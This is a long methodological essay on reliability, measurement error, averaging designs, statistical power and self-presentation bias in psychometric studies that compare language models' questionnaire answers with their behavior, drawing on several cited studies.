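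This correction removes only the errors in the ratings used to evaluate a test, because errors in the test itself limit its usefulness. For verbosity it gives .40 / √.31, or .72, almost the same as the full correction. The objection is therefore weak against Contreras's figures, as long as the company also averages 30 runs of each item. It would be stronger against a value corrected for sensitivity to wording, which would describe a questionnaire averaged over many paraphrases that no one has written.

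### Correcting only the human side

One-sided correction has a different role in studies where a language model plays the part of particular people. Each data point in these studies is a simulated person, and the same model simulates all of them. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models the answers of 816 Chinese participants to 20 Big Five items and asked the models to fill in nine other questionnaires as each participant would. They then compared the correlations between scales in the models' answers with those in the participants' real answers.

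The models reproduced the pattern of human correlations but exaggerated it. For Gemini 2.5, the slope relating the model's correlations to the human ones was 1.42, so its correlations were typically about 40 percent stronger. Liu and colleagues suspected that random error in people's answers had weakened the human correlations. When they corrected only the human correlations, using Cronbach's alpha, the slopes of all the models dropped to around 1.0. A drop of this size makes sense because the average human alpha was .75. Correcting for that raises a typical human correlation by a third, which would lower a slope of 1.42 to about 1.07.

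They concluded that models filter out the noise in human answers and reproduce the correlations between true scores. In support, they showed that adding more and more random noise to the predictions of an ordinary linear regression lowered its slope from 1.55 to 1.12. Correlations were also slightly stronger among 309 participants who hadn't rushed than in the full sample (a slope of 1.08).

But predictions can exaggerate correlations for reasons other than measurement error. Suppose that extraversion correlates .30 with resilience, and that the best linear prediction of resilience from all 20 answers correlates .60 with actual resilience. Extraversion will then correlate .30 / .60, or .50, with *predicted* resilience, even if the answers contain no error. This happens because the prediction leaves out whatever part of resilience the 20 answers can't predict, including real differences between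 people. The regression's slope of 1.55 shows that a method that uses no knowledge of psychology can produce the same exaggeration. A corrected slope near 1.0 could therefore reflect noise filtering or coincidence.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, ran a similar study with different results. Using data from 272 Taiwanese students who had completed seven questionnaires, they gave 14 versions of the open models Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 each student's answers to one questionnaire at a time and asked them to predict the answers to the other six. They also corrected only the human correlations, but for models with at least 7 billion parameters, the result depended on the scales used.

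| Human scales in the comparison | Pairs of scales | Corrected slopes |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 subscales | 116 to 120 | .62 to .92 |
| Subscales with an alpha of at least .60 | 62 to 66 | .78 to 1.05 |
| Subscales with an alpha of at least .70 | 36 | .80 to 1.05 |
| Subscales with an alpha of at least .80 | 10 | 1.22 to 1.36 |
| Seven whole questionnaires | 21 | 1.19 to 1.39 |

The models seem to understate human correlations with all 16 subscales but to exaggerate them with the seven whole questionnaires. Hsu and colleagues attribute the low slopes to overcorrection. Their Big Five test had only two items per trait, and the alpha for agreeableness was .30. Alpha is a poor measure of reliability for such short scales, so the test's developers relied on retest reliability instead. If the real reliability of the agreeableness scale were .60, using .30 would make every corrected correlation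 with it about 40 percent too large. Hsu and colleagues also cut off corrected values at 1 and −1.

The diagnosis is convincing for the first row, but it doesn't show that the last two rows are right. Nine subscales have alphas of at least .70, the usual standard, and their slopes are still around 1. The slopes rise clearly above 1 only when the comparison is limited to five subscales and ten pairs, so the rise may reflect which pairs are left. The whole-questionnaire analysis is weak for a different reason, since it uses a single alpha for 20 items about positive and negative feelings. It therefore remains uncertain whether the models exaggerate the correlations between people's true scores.

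### Do simulated respondents have measurement error?

Hsu and colleagues did not correct the models' correlations because, they argued, a model "has no measurement-error reliability analogue at the subject level". This is nearly true of identical reruns in their study. They recorded the most probable answer option, so repeating a prompt should give the same score for the same simulated student. But as a general claim, it is wrong for at least three reasons.

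A researcher can calculate reliability across simulated people in the same way as across real ones, contrary to the claim that it has no analogue at this level. Liu and colleagues found an average alpha of .87 for the models' answers. This figure may overstate reliability, because a model that forms one broad impression of a person and answers every item from it will give very consistent answers.

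Second, the wording of the prompt matters. Hsu and colleagues tested one model, Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, on 50 students with several prompt formats and two ways of reading off the answers, and the slopes ranged from 1.33 to 1.50. Shifting every score by the same amount would not have changed the slopes, so some simulated students' scores must have moved more than others', as in a model-by-wording interaction. The number of usable pairs of scales also differed between formats, which may explain part of the range.

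Third, the prompt contains human error, because each simulated student is built from one real student's answers on one occasion. If that student had been distracted and marked a few items differently, the prompt and the predictions would have been different too. The model's score for that student would then vary from one administration of the questionnaire to the next, even though the model always gives the same output for the same prompt.

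Leaving the models' side uncorrected can still be reasonable, because some of these errors don't shrink the correlation. A slip in the student's answers affects both the student's score on the questionnaire in the prompt and the model's predictions from it, so dividing by a reliability that counts such slips as error would overcorrect. Uneven reactions to the prompt's wording, however, lower the correlation. With a reliability of .87 for the predicted scores, correcting for these reactions would raise the model's correlations with human scores by about 7 percent and the correlations between two predicted scores by about 15 percent. Slopes of 1.0 would become roughly 1.07 or 1.15, which slightly weakens the case that models reproduce true-score correlations exactly. Estimating the effect of wording directly would require running every simulated student under several equivalent prompts and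 checking whether the students keep the same order.

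## Repeated sampling, varied wording and the number of models needed

The correction for attenuation estimates what a study would have found with better measurements. A researcher can also collect better measurements, usually by taking more and averaging them. How much this helps depends on what changes from one measurement to the next.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 for the reliability of a lengthened or repeated test. Averaging k measurements leaves the variance of the true scores unchanged and divides the variance of the random errors by k. If a single measurement has reliability ρ, it follows that

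reliability of the average = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

When ρ is .50, the average of four measurements has a reliability of .80, the average of 19 has .95 and the average of 99 has .99. The first few repetitions bring most of the benefit. Rearranging the formula gives the number of measurements needed to reach a target:

k = target × (1 − ρ) / (ρ × (1 − target))

The formula assumes that the measurements share the same true scores and have independent errors of equal size. This is doubtful for panels of language-model judges.

 

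*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses a panel of five judges from different companies. The paper treats its Spearman-Brown figure as an upper bound because lasting differences between these judges don't shrink as the formula predicts.

### From 15 runs back to one

Repeated runs of a questionnaire fit the assumption much better, since each run uses the same prompt and a fresh conversation. They may still not be perfectly interchangeable. For example, Contreras collected about 80 percent of DeepSeek R1's answers through the developer's service and the rest through Microsoft's, and two hosts may run a model slightly differently.

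The correlations of .965 to .994 that Contreras found between the first and last 15 runs are reliabilities of 15-run averages. Solving the formula for the reliability of one run gives

reliability of one run = R / (15 − 14 × R)

where R is the reliability of the 15-run average. For deference, this is .965 / (15 − 13.51), or about .65.

| Scale | 15-run average (published) | One run (calculated) | 30-run average (calculated) |
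|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .991 | .88 | .995 |
| Deference | .965 | .65 | .982 |
| Guardedness | .975 | .72 | .987 |
| Boldness | .992 | .89 | .996 |
| Verbosity | .994 | .92 | .997 |

Part of the near-perfect stability therefore comes from averaging. If a study ran the deference scale only once, the ceiling on its correlation with behavior would be √.65, or .81, even if the behavior score were perfectly reliable. One run already averages the answers to between 10 and 29 items, depending on the scale, so a shorter questionnaire would probably be less reliable.

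Deference has the lowest reliability mainly because the models differ so little on it. Their scores vary only about half as much on deference as on responsiveness, but the error in a single run has an SD of about .23 points for deference and .24 for responsiveness, as estimated from the reliabilities and the published spread of the models' scores.

Lin suggests adding runs until a model's mean score is precise enough, for example until its 95 percent confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 points on either side of the mean. With an error SD of .24, about six runs would be enough. Six runs would give the deference scale a reliability of about .92, so the other 24 of the 30 runs add little.

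### What more runs can't remove

More runs of one prompt don't reduce a model's particular reaction to its wording. Suppose that the variance of the scores is .5 for real differences between models, .3 for the model-by-wording interaction and .2 for the residual noise between runs. With w wordings and r runs of each, the reliability formula for averages becomes

reliability = .5 / (.5 + .3 / w + .2 / (w × r))

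The next table gives the results, along with the ceilings on the correlation with behavior.

| Design | Reliability | Ceiling with a perfect behavior score | Ceiling with a behavior reliability of .50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 run | .50 | .71 | .50 |
| 1 wording, 30 runs | .62 | .79 | .56 |
| 2 wordings, 1 run each | .67 | .82 | .58 |
| 10 wordings, 3 runs each | .93 | .97 | .68 |
| 30 wordings, 1 run each | .97 | .98 | .70 |

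With one wording, reliability cannot exceed .5 / (.5 + .3), or .625, however many runs the researcher adds. Two wordings with one run each give higher reliability than that. Ten wordings with three runs each take the same 30 answers per item as 30 runs of one wording, but leave far less error.

The example also shows how the Spearman-Brown formula can overestimate reliability. Given a single-run reliability of .50, it predicts .97 for 30 repetitions. That is correct if each repetition uses a new wording, but the true figure is .62 if all 30 use the same one. The rerun reliability of .99 would not reveal the overestimate.

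Thirty wordings with one run each give the highest reliability in the table, but one run per wording isn't enough to separate the model-by-wording interaction from the noise between runs. Three runs per wording make that possible, and ten good paraphrases are easier to write and check than thirty. The paraphrases also have to vary the features that could bias answers. If all ten are forward-keyed, for instance, a model's tendency to agree will affect every one.

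The variances in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for Contreras's questionnaire. Wording can matter much less in other settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analyzed a safety benchmark in which differences between three language-model judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, all the terms involving the prompt accounted for 2.7 percent. These figures concern error in an average benchmark score rather than in the ranking of models on a personality scale, so they can't replace the missing measurements. But they show why the paper recommends a small pilot study to find the largest source of error before spending the main budget.

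Repetition was an inefficient way to reduce error in both tests. In the safety benchmark, three wordings and three judges with no repetition cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of the basic design of one wording and one judge. Five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the basic design and reduced the error by only a further 5 percent. On MMLU, asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as allocating the same number of calls based on the pilot.

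What counts as error depends on what the researcher wants to compare. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses a reliability formula of the same form to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models. Because the audit compares prompts, disagreement between models is a source of error. In a trait–behavior study across models, differences between models are what the researcher wants to measure, and variation between prompts is a source of error.

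### Scoring from answer probabilities

Some companies let researchers see the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token. A researcher can then calculate the average answer directly instead of estimating it from many runs:

expected score = Σ k × p(k) / Σ p(k)

Here k is an answer option from 1 to 5, and p(k) is its probability. Dividing by the sum excludes any probability that the model assigns to words other than the five options. Suppose the probabilities of options 1 to 5 are .02, .08, .20, .45 and .15, with .10 left for everything else. The expected score is 3.33 / .90, or 3.70, which the average score would approach as the number of valid runs increased.

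With these probabilities, one sampled answer has an SD of .92, so an average of 30 answers has a standard error of .17. For a scale of 20 such items with independent errors, the standard error drops to about .04. This is why sampled and calculated scores correlated at .999 in the seven models for which Contreras could compare them.

Probability scoring takes one call per item instead of 30, but it is equivalent to unlimited reruns of a single wording. In the example with variances of .5, .3 and .2, its reliability for comparing models would be .5 / (.5 + .3), or .625. Applying it once to each of ten wordings would raise the reliability to .5 / (.5 + .03), or .94.

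Contreras had planned to use probabilities as the main score for the seven models, but used repeated sampling for all 25 so that every score came from the same method. Sampling also allowed a comparison between two halves of the runs, which isn't possible with a probability score because it is a single fixed number per item. Models that reason before answering still need several runs.

### Averaging behavior

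The same formulas apply to behavior scores, which were much less reliable than the questionnaire in Contreras's study. Human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of .31, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Reaching .80 would take

.80 × (1 − .31) / (.31 × (1 − .80)) = 8.9

times as many ratings, or roughly 330 per model. Guardedness, which started at .62, would need only about 90. For verbosity, the ceiling would rise from .56 to about .89.

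Each rater judged six replies for $2.50. At that rate, about 8,100 ratings for the 25 models would cost around $3,400, which is manageable. That estimate excludes fees and the practice and monitoring items that raters also completed.

The extra ratings should cover new replies, so that one unusually long answer counts for less. People rated only 7 to 19 of Contreras's 100 replies from each model, so 330 ratings could cover all 100 about three times each. But the replies would still come from only 20 prompts. If some models are wordy mainly on certain topics, more replies to those prompts wouldn't show how the models behave on others, just as repeating a question doesn't show how they respond to other wordings.

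The personality psychologist Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that people's average behavior over several days is much more consistent than their single acts. Averages over one set of days often correlate at around .90 with averages over another, compared with .10 to .30 for single acts. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter from W. W. Norton, explains that a person is a little more assertive than usual on some occasions and a little less on others, and that these deviations tend to cancel out in an average.

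Averaging also raises the correlation with a questionnaire. If a trait score correlates r with one act, and different acts correlate ρ with each other, its expected correlation with the average of k acts is

correlation with the average = r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With r and ρ both at .20, the correlation is .20 for one act, .38 for the average of ten and .44 for the average of 100. It can't exceed .20 / √.20, or about .45, however many acts are averaged. Research on people has found similar values. Across 15 studies where participants reported their current behavior several times a day, trait questionnaire scores correlated between .42 and .56 with average behavior, well above Mischel's .20 to .30 for behavior in a particular situation.

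The higher correlation applies only to averages. In the example, the questionnaire still correlates at .20 with the next single act, however many earlier acts the researcher has averaged. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* draws the same distinction for people, finding that traits predict long-run trends well but momentary behavior only weakly. A company can use the higher correlation to judge how well a questionnaire predicts the average length of a model's replies over a year, but it needs the single-act correlation to judge how well one predicts whether the model will reveal a password in a particular conversation.

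Epstein also warned that inappropriate averaging can lower both reliability and validity. The guardedness ratings may be an example, since they correlated positively with self-ratings on the four prompts meant to bring out caution but not across all 20. The other 16 prompts give a model little reason to be cautious, so including them in the average may produce a stable score for something other than caution. This is a reason to choose prompts that give the behavior a chance to appear.

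### How many models a study needs

More measurements per model can't make up for having too few models. The power of a study is its probability of finding a statistically significant correlation when a correlation of a given size exists. For the usual 5 percent significance level and a power of 80 percent, the approximate number of models is

N = 3 + 7.85 / z²

where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) and r is the correlation that the researcher expects to observe.

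| Expected observed correlation | Models needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| .10 | about 780 |
| .20 | about 190 |
| .30 | about 85 |
| .40 | about 50 |
| .50 | about 30 |

Contreras also estimates that detecting a correlation of .40 takes about 50 models. With 25 models, the power is roughly 50 percent for a correlation of .40 and 16 percent for one of .20. Power reaches 80 percent only when the correlation is about .53. A nonsignificant result for a single scale was therefore likely even if the questionnaire modestly predicted behavior.

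The table lists observed correlations, which random error has already reduced, so better measurement lowers the number of models needed. Suppose the true correlation is .40 and the questionnaire has almost no error. If the behavior score has a reliability of .31, the expected observed correlation is .22 and the study needs about 156 models. Raising that reliability to .80 increases the expected correlation to .36 and reduces the number to about 59. Even with perfect measurement, the study would need 47 models.

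### Related models and repeated observations

The power calculation assumes that the models are independent. Contreras's 25 models came from 17 developers, with four from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, and two from DeepSeek. Models from one developer often share training data and methods. If each developer's models were identical, the study would have 17 independent data points instead of 25. The real number could be even lower, because different developers also train on much of the same text.

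The verbosity scale depended partly on one company's models. A test left out each developer's models in turn and compared how strongly each item was associated with its scale before and after the removal, using a similarity coefficient for which .95 or more counts as equivalent. Without OpenAI's four models, the coefficient for verbosity fell to .611. The correlation between self-rated and human-rated verbosity persisted after every removal.

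However, models from the same family are not always similar. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires and scored each model on the main dimension the questionnaires shared. The scores ran from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.54. The gap within each pair is about two thirds of the full range. Counting developers may therefore understate the number of independent data points on some scales, so researchers should estimate the similarity within families for each measure.

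Extra runs don't add models either. Treating 30 runs of each of 25 models as 750 independent data points would make a correlation of .09 look significant (p = .014). Lin calls this error pseudoreplication and recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units rather than the number of responses. If a study has fewer than about five models, he advises treating the results as descriptions of those models only.

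The method used to account for repeated observations of the same model can change the conclusion. Contreras analyzed the 906 individual ratings with three such methods. The link between self-rated and human-rated verbosity was significant with one (p = .011) but not with another (p = .10), and the interval from the third included zero.

In a within-model study, where each data point is a condition, a researcher can add data points by testing new system prompts. Rerunning a condition only makes an existing point more precise. The study's conclusions about models in general still depend on how many models it tested, however many conditions it includes.

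### A design for an interpretable null result

A correlation near zero is informative only if the study would probably have detected a correlation large enough to matter. The following design assumes the smallest true correlation of interest is .40 and uses the invented variances from the wording example.

1. **Set the target in advance.** Choose the scale, the matching behavior and the smallest correlation of interest, and register them publicly before collecting data. Lin recommends limiting the main analysis to one test or a few and labeling the rest as exploratory.
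2. **Run a pilot.** Give about ten models five wordings with three runs each, and collect several replies to each of several behavioral prompts. Use the results to estimate the sources of error and adjust the numbers below.
3. **Vary the wording.** Give every model the same ten wordings, three times each, with every item in a fresh conversation. Reverse the answer options in half of the wordings, and balance forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. With the invented variances, the reliability is .93.
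4. **Measure behavior broadly.** Use many prompts that give the behavior a chance to appear, in conversations separate from the questionnaire. Have people rate many different replies, and aim for a reliability of at least .80 between sets of ratings that share no prompts.
5. **Test enough models.** The ceiling is now √(.93 × .80), or .86, so a true correlation of .40 should appear as about .35. Detecting it with 80 percent power takes about 64 independent models, and more if many are related. For 100 items, this means 192,000 answers, fewer than the 258,097 that Contreras collected from 25 models.
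6. **Include a measure that should correlate with the behavior score.** In Contreras's study, human and language-model ratings of behavior correlated .51 on average, which showed that the human ratings contained real differences between models. Without such a check, a null result could mean that the behavior score measures nothing.
7. **Analyze models, not responses.** Use one data point per model. Calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole developers, and repeat the analysis with only one model from each.
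8. **Compare the corrected interval with the target.** If 64 independent models produce an observed correlation of zero, the 95 percent interval runs from about −.25 to .25. Dividing by .86 widens it to −.29 to .29, which excludes .40. With 25 models and a behavior reliability of .31, the corrected interval around zero would run from −.71 to .71, and even a strong relation would remain possible.

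## Stable scores that still do not predict behavior

Averaging over runs and wordings removes errors that change from one administration to the next, but it leaves systematic errors in place. For example, if a company has trained a model to describe itself as warm and patient, the model will probably do so in every run and under every reasonable wording, whether or not its replies are warm and patient.

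### How bias can make a score more reliable

As with changes of wording, a systematic error affects correlations across models only if it differs between models. To include such an error, the equation for an observed score needs another term:

observed score = trait + bias + random error

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure, and the trait and the bias together make up the true score. If the three parts are unrelated, the average of k runs has

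rerun reliability = [V(trait) + V(bias)] / [V(trait) + V(bias) + V(error) / k]

correlation with the trait = √( V(trait) / [V(trait) + V(bias) + V(error) / k] )

The variance of the bias appears in both the numerator and denominator of the first fraction, but only in the denominator of the second. More bias variance therefore raises reliability and weakens the correlation with the trait. The next table uses invented variances of .20 for the trait, .10 for random error and, in the biased questionnaire, .30 for bias.

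| Questionnaire | Runs | Rerun reliability | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | .67 | .82 |
| Biased | 1 | .83 | .58 |
| Unbiased | 30 | .98 | .99 |
| Biased | 30 | .99 | .63 |

A researcher who compared only single-run reliabilities would choose the biased questionnaire. Thirty runs bring its reliability close to 1, but its correlation with the trait can't rise above √(.20 / .50), or .63, however many runs the researcher adds.

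Suppose a perfectly measured behavior correlates .40 with the trait and is unrelated to the bias. With 30 runs, the unbiased questionnaire should correlate about .40 with the behavior and the biased one about .25. Correcting for attenuation doesn't recover the difference, because dividing .25 by √.99 still gives about .25.

### Agreement bias and socially desirable answers

Agreement bias inflates Cronbach's alpha, as in the BFI's extraversion scale. It also raises rerun reliability, because a model that agrees with every statement gets the same score every time. Some questionnaires, such as the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), have no reverse-keyed items to offset this bias. The PVQ-40 describes 40 people who each care about something, such as wealth, safety or adventure, and asks respondents how similar each person is to them.

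Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave the PVQ-40 values questionnaire to eight open models. On a scale from 1 to 6, Qwen 3 30B scored 6.00 for stimulation (a wish for excitement and novelty) and 5.30 for security, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 1.33 and 1.30. People who care a lot about excitement tend to care less about security, so the gap between these models probably comes more from how readily each one chooses "like me" than from their values. When researchers give this questionnaire to people, they usually subtract each person's average rating to remove such differences.

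Reverse-keyed items don't remove socially desirable answering, the tendency to choose answers that make the respondent look good. A model that presents itself as kind will agree that it has a forgiving nature and disagree that it starts quarrels. After reverse scoring, both answers count toward high agreeableness, so the two kinds of item give consistent scores. Across models, this raises Cronbach's alpha only if some models answer this way more than others. If they all do it equally, they all score near the desirable end, and their scores don't distinguish them.

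The questionnaire scores in Song and colleagues' study fit this description. All eight models scored lower on neuroticism than on any other Big Five trait, and seven scored lowest on power among the ten values. These low scores could also be accurate, since developers try to make models calm and unassuming.

Comparing the models with their earlier versions helps separate the two possibilities. Song and colleagues tested four models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models' scores for benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of .88 points. A measure of how likely the models were to write benevolent, universalist or agreeable replies rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero. Training changed the models' likely replies in other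 ways that were fairly similar across all four models, but those changes didn't match the changes in questionnaire scores.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that the same kind of training also makes scores more stable. They compared six small base models with their trained versions, running each under three system prompts and three temperatures, three times each. The trained models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their scores varied significantly less on five of six scales. The summary of the 2026 conference version adds that self-descriptions become more internally consistent as well as more socially desirable. Higher reliability after training is therefore poor evidence that the questionnaire has become more accurate, because a model that had learned to present itself in a certain way would also give more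 reliable scores.

### Questionnaires and likely replies in eight models

In their main test, Song and colleagues compared what models claim about themselves with the replies the models are likely to write. They used the PVQ-40, the 44-item BFI, and a short version of each, with 21 and 10 items respectively. They ran the models at temperature 0 and averaged the scores from two opposite orders of the answer options.

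The behavior measure comes from Value Portrait, an existing dataset of 104 real requests from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column, each with five candidate replies. In one request, the writer asks whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. For the dataset, 681 people filled in values and personality questionnaires and rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply got a tag for a value or trait if its ratings correlated at least .30 with people's scores on that value or trait. So people who scored higher on benevolence tended to rate replies tagged "benevolence" as more similar to their own thinking.

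The models never saw the candidates as options. For each request, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would write each candidate word for word, and took the logarithm:

log-probability of a reply = Σ log p(token)

A model's benevolence score is the log-probability of the replies tagged "benevolence", averaged within each request and then across requests. Song and colleagues see this as an advantage over earlier work, such as *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld and colleagues, 2026), which used generated situational judgment tests. They think many earlier measures of behavior lacked independent evidence linking them to the intended traits.

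The study computes each correlation within a single model, across values or traits. A high correlation means that the values a model scores highest on in the questionnaire are also the ones its likely replies express most. It doesn't show whether models that score higher on benevolence than others are more benevolent. Comparing values within a model also removes some agreement bias, because rating every description one point too high doesn't change the order of the model's ten values.

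The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over the eight models. The last two rows divide each reply's log-probability by its length.

| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Likely replies and long questionnaire | .31 | .26 |
| Likely replies and short questionnaire | .28 | .11 |
| Likely replies (per token) and long questionnaire | −.04 | .17 |
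| Likely replies (per token) and short questionnaire | −.16 | .14 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other much better than with the likely replies, and the difference was significant for both values (p = .004) and the Big Five (p = .016). The figures of .74 and .77 are somewhat inflated because the short questionnaires repeat much of the content of the long ones. Results varied widely between models. For the Big Five, the correlation with the long questionnaire ranged from −.50 for two models to .90 for Qwen 3 235B, but such extremes can easily arise by chance when there are only five traits to rank.

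### How unreliable the replies measure would have to be

Could random error explain the drop from .74 to .31? The attenuation formula gives the reliability that the replies measure would need to have:

required reliability = (observed r / true r)² / reliability of the questionnaire

If the true correlation were 1 and only random error lowered the observed correlation, the required reliability would be about .13 for values (.31² / .74) and about .09 for the Big Five (.26² / .77). These figures are approximate because the inputs are averages of rank correlations over very few values or traits. The required reliability is higher if the true correlation is lower.

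| Assumed true correlation | Required reliability, values | Required reliability, Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | .13 | .09 |
| .80 | .20 | .14 |
| .60 | .36 | .24 |
| .40 | .81 | .55 |

A reliability of .13 would be very low for a questionnaire, but the replies measure may be that poor. It should have almost no rerun error, because the log-probabilities come directly from the model, but a different set of requests might put the values in a different order. Song and colleagues calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variance in a model's item scores that depends on which value or trait an item represents. For the replies, η² averaged .038 for values and .018 for the Big Five, about what randomly assigned tags would give. If the average scores for benevolence and power differ no more than the averages of two random groups of replies, their order could easily change with new requests.

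The results for individual models are also consistent with random error, which should lower the correlation least where the replies measure has the most signal. The two models with the highest η² for values, Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B, also had the highest correlations between likely replies and the PVQ-40, at .72 and .52. With only eight models, though, this pattern may be a coincidence.

The replies measure also has systematic errors. A long reply is less probable than a short one because it has more tokens. Without a correction for length, benevolence scored highest in seven of the eight models, which could happen whatever the models' values were if the replies tagged "benevolence" are short. The correlation fell from .31 to −.04 after the correction, which suggests that length has a large effect on the results. Some of the candidates are also replies that a model would hardly ever write.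 When Song and colleagues ranked the five candidates together with ten replies the model had written, the best candidate for the two Gemma models typically came 11th, behind all ten of the model's own.

Song and colleagues argue that the dataset isn't the cause, citing evidence from people. Participants gave higher ratings to replies that matched their questionnaire profiles, even when the researchers had used other participants' data to assign the tags. The effect was statistically clear but very small, with partial correlations of .06 for values and .03 for traits on single ratings. People's average ratings of the replies also differed by value more than chance would predict, while the models' log-probabilities did not, so the replies carry some information about values. But people rated how much they identified with a reply, whereas log-probabilities measure how likely a model is to write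 it word for word. The corresponding result for the Big Five also wasn't significant.

The low agreement of .31 and .26 is therefore weak evidence against the questionnaires on its own, because it could come from bias in the self-reports or from a behavior measure that barely distinguishes one value from another.

### Disguising what the items measure

An experiment with rewritten items gives better evidence of bias. Most questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. Song and colleagues showed seven of the models individual items and asked whether each measured a particular value or trait. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms, was between .69 and .83 for the four questionnaires and .09 for the requests and replies. A model that recognizes that an item measures agreeableness can answer as an agreeable assistant would, and do the same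 for every other item on the scale.

The researchers rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and the BFI to make the subject less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The rewording only partly hid the subject, since the models' average F1 score fell from .70 to .63 for values and from .85 to .68 for the Big Five.

| | Values, original | Values, disguised | Big Five, original | Big Five, disguised |
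|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by value or trait (η²) | .53 | .43 | .49 | .24 |
| Correlation with likely replies | .31 | .42 | .26 | .46 |

The disguised Big Five items were less consistent in all eight models. For values, consistency dropped in only five of the eight, and the drop wasn't significant (p = .078). Yet the disguised questionnaires agreed better with the likely replies. If random error had caused the weak link between scores and replies, a less consistent questionnaire should have predicted the replies worse. The opposite result is expected when part of a questionnaire's consistency comes from bias, as in the earlier table with invented variances.

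The rewritten items are more concrete as well as less obvious, and their concreteness could also explain the higher correlations, since concrete questions predict people's behavior better than broad ones do. Concrete items should also be less consistent with each other, because two specific habits have less in common than two general descriptions of the same trait. Separating the two explanations would require items that are concrete but still obvious, such as "talks a lot at parties because they are very extraverted". The estimate of the rise in the correlations is also imprecise, since it rests on eight models with ten values or five traits each.

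Results from the four pairs of base and trained models favor the explanation based on recognition, at least for values. Training raised η² from .42 to .61 on the original items but left it at .45 on the disguised items. Concreteness alone wouldn't explain why training makes answers more consistent only when the subject of an item is obvious. The contrast had the same direction in all four pairs, which gives the smallest p-value possible with so few pairs (.0625). The Big Five showed no consistent pattern.

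### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compares models instead of traits, so its correlations are relevant to a developer choosing between models. The researchers gave the tests to 17 models, five times each, and changed the prompt in three ways. The table shows the share of answers that stayed the same, with medians calculated from the published results for each model.

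| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | .55 | .62 | .63 |
| Reversed answer options | .76 | .65 | .59 |
| Question mark instead of colon at the end | mostly .75 or more | mostly .75 or more | mostly .75 or more |

Rewording changed more answers than reversal did on the sexism and racism tests, yet the paper criticizes only the results for reversal. It compared the results for rewording with the consistency of 144 people, but its standard for reversal was that almost no answers should change, because the meaning stayed the same. The share of unchanged answers isn't a reliability coefficient, so it can't be used in the attenuation formula.

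The test scores correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. Higher sexism scores went with higher racism scores (.47), respect for authority with a protective, condescending kind of sexism (.43), and concern for fairness with less hostile sexism (−.37). With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about .48 to be significant, so each of these could be chance. Even if they are not, a tendency to give socially desirable answers could explain the first and third without any real attitudes behind the answers, because models with more of this tendency will reject both sexist and racist statements and endorse fairness.

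To measure behavior, the researchers used tasks that resemble ordinary requests:

- **Sexism.** Models wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men who were matched in age and occupation. The score reflects how much more often stereotypically female words appeared in the women's letters and stereotypically male words in the men's.
- **Racism.** Models recommended neighborhoods in ten American cities to users who described themselves as white or Black. The score is the difference in the neighborhoods' average prosperity.
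- **Morality.** Models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld values such as loyalty or fairness.

No test had more than a weak positive correlation with the matching behavior. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so the models that rejected prejudiced statements most firmly tended to behave with more bias. Within a model family, larger models often had lower scores on the racism test but larger gaps in their housing recommendations.

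With 16 models, random error could still turn a positive relation into a negative one by chance. If it did not, the negative results point to a systematic difference between the two situations. The researchers suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If larger models have had more effective safety training, they would score better on the test without writing fairer letters.

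But the behavior scores can be biased too. The list of stereotypically female words used to score the letters includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Since "her" is the female counterpart of both "him" and "his", a model that wrote the same letters for women and men, changing only the pronouns, would seem to use more female-stereotyped words for women. The size of this error depends on how many possessives a model uses, which has nothing to do with sexism. It affects one of the five word categories in the score and may have changed the ranking of models whose letters were otherwise similar.

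### Self-reports and tasks within one model

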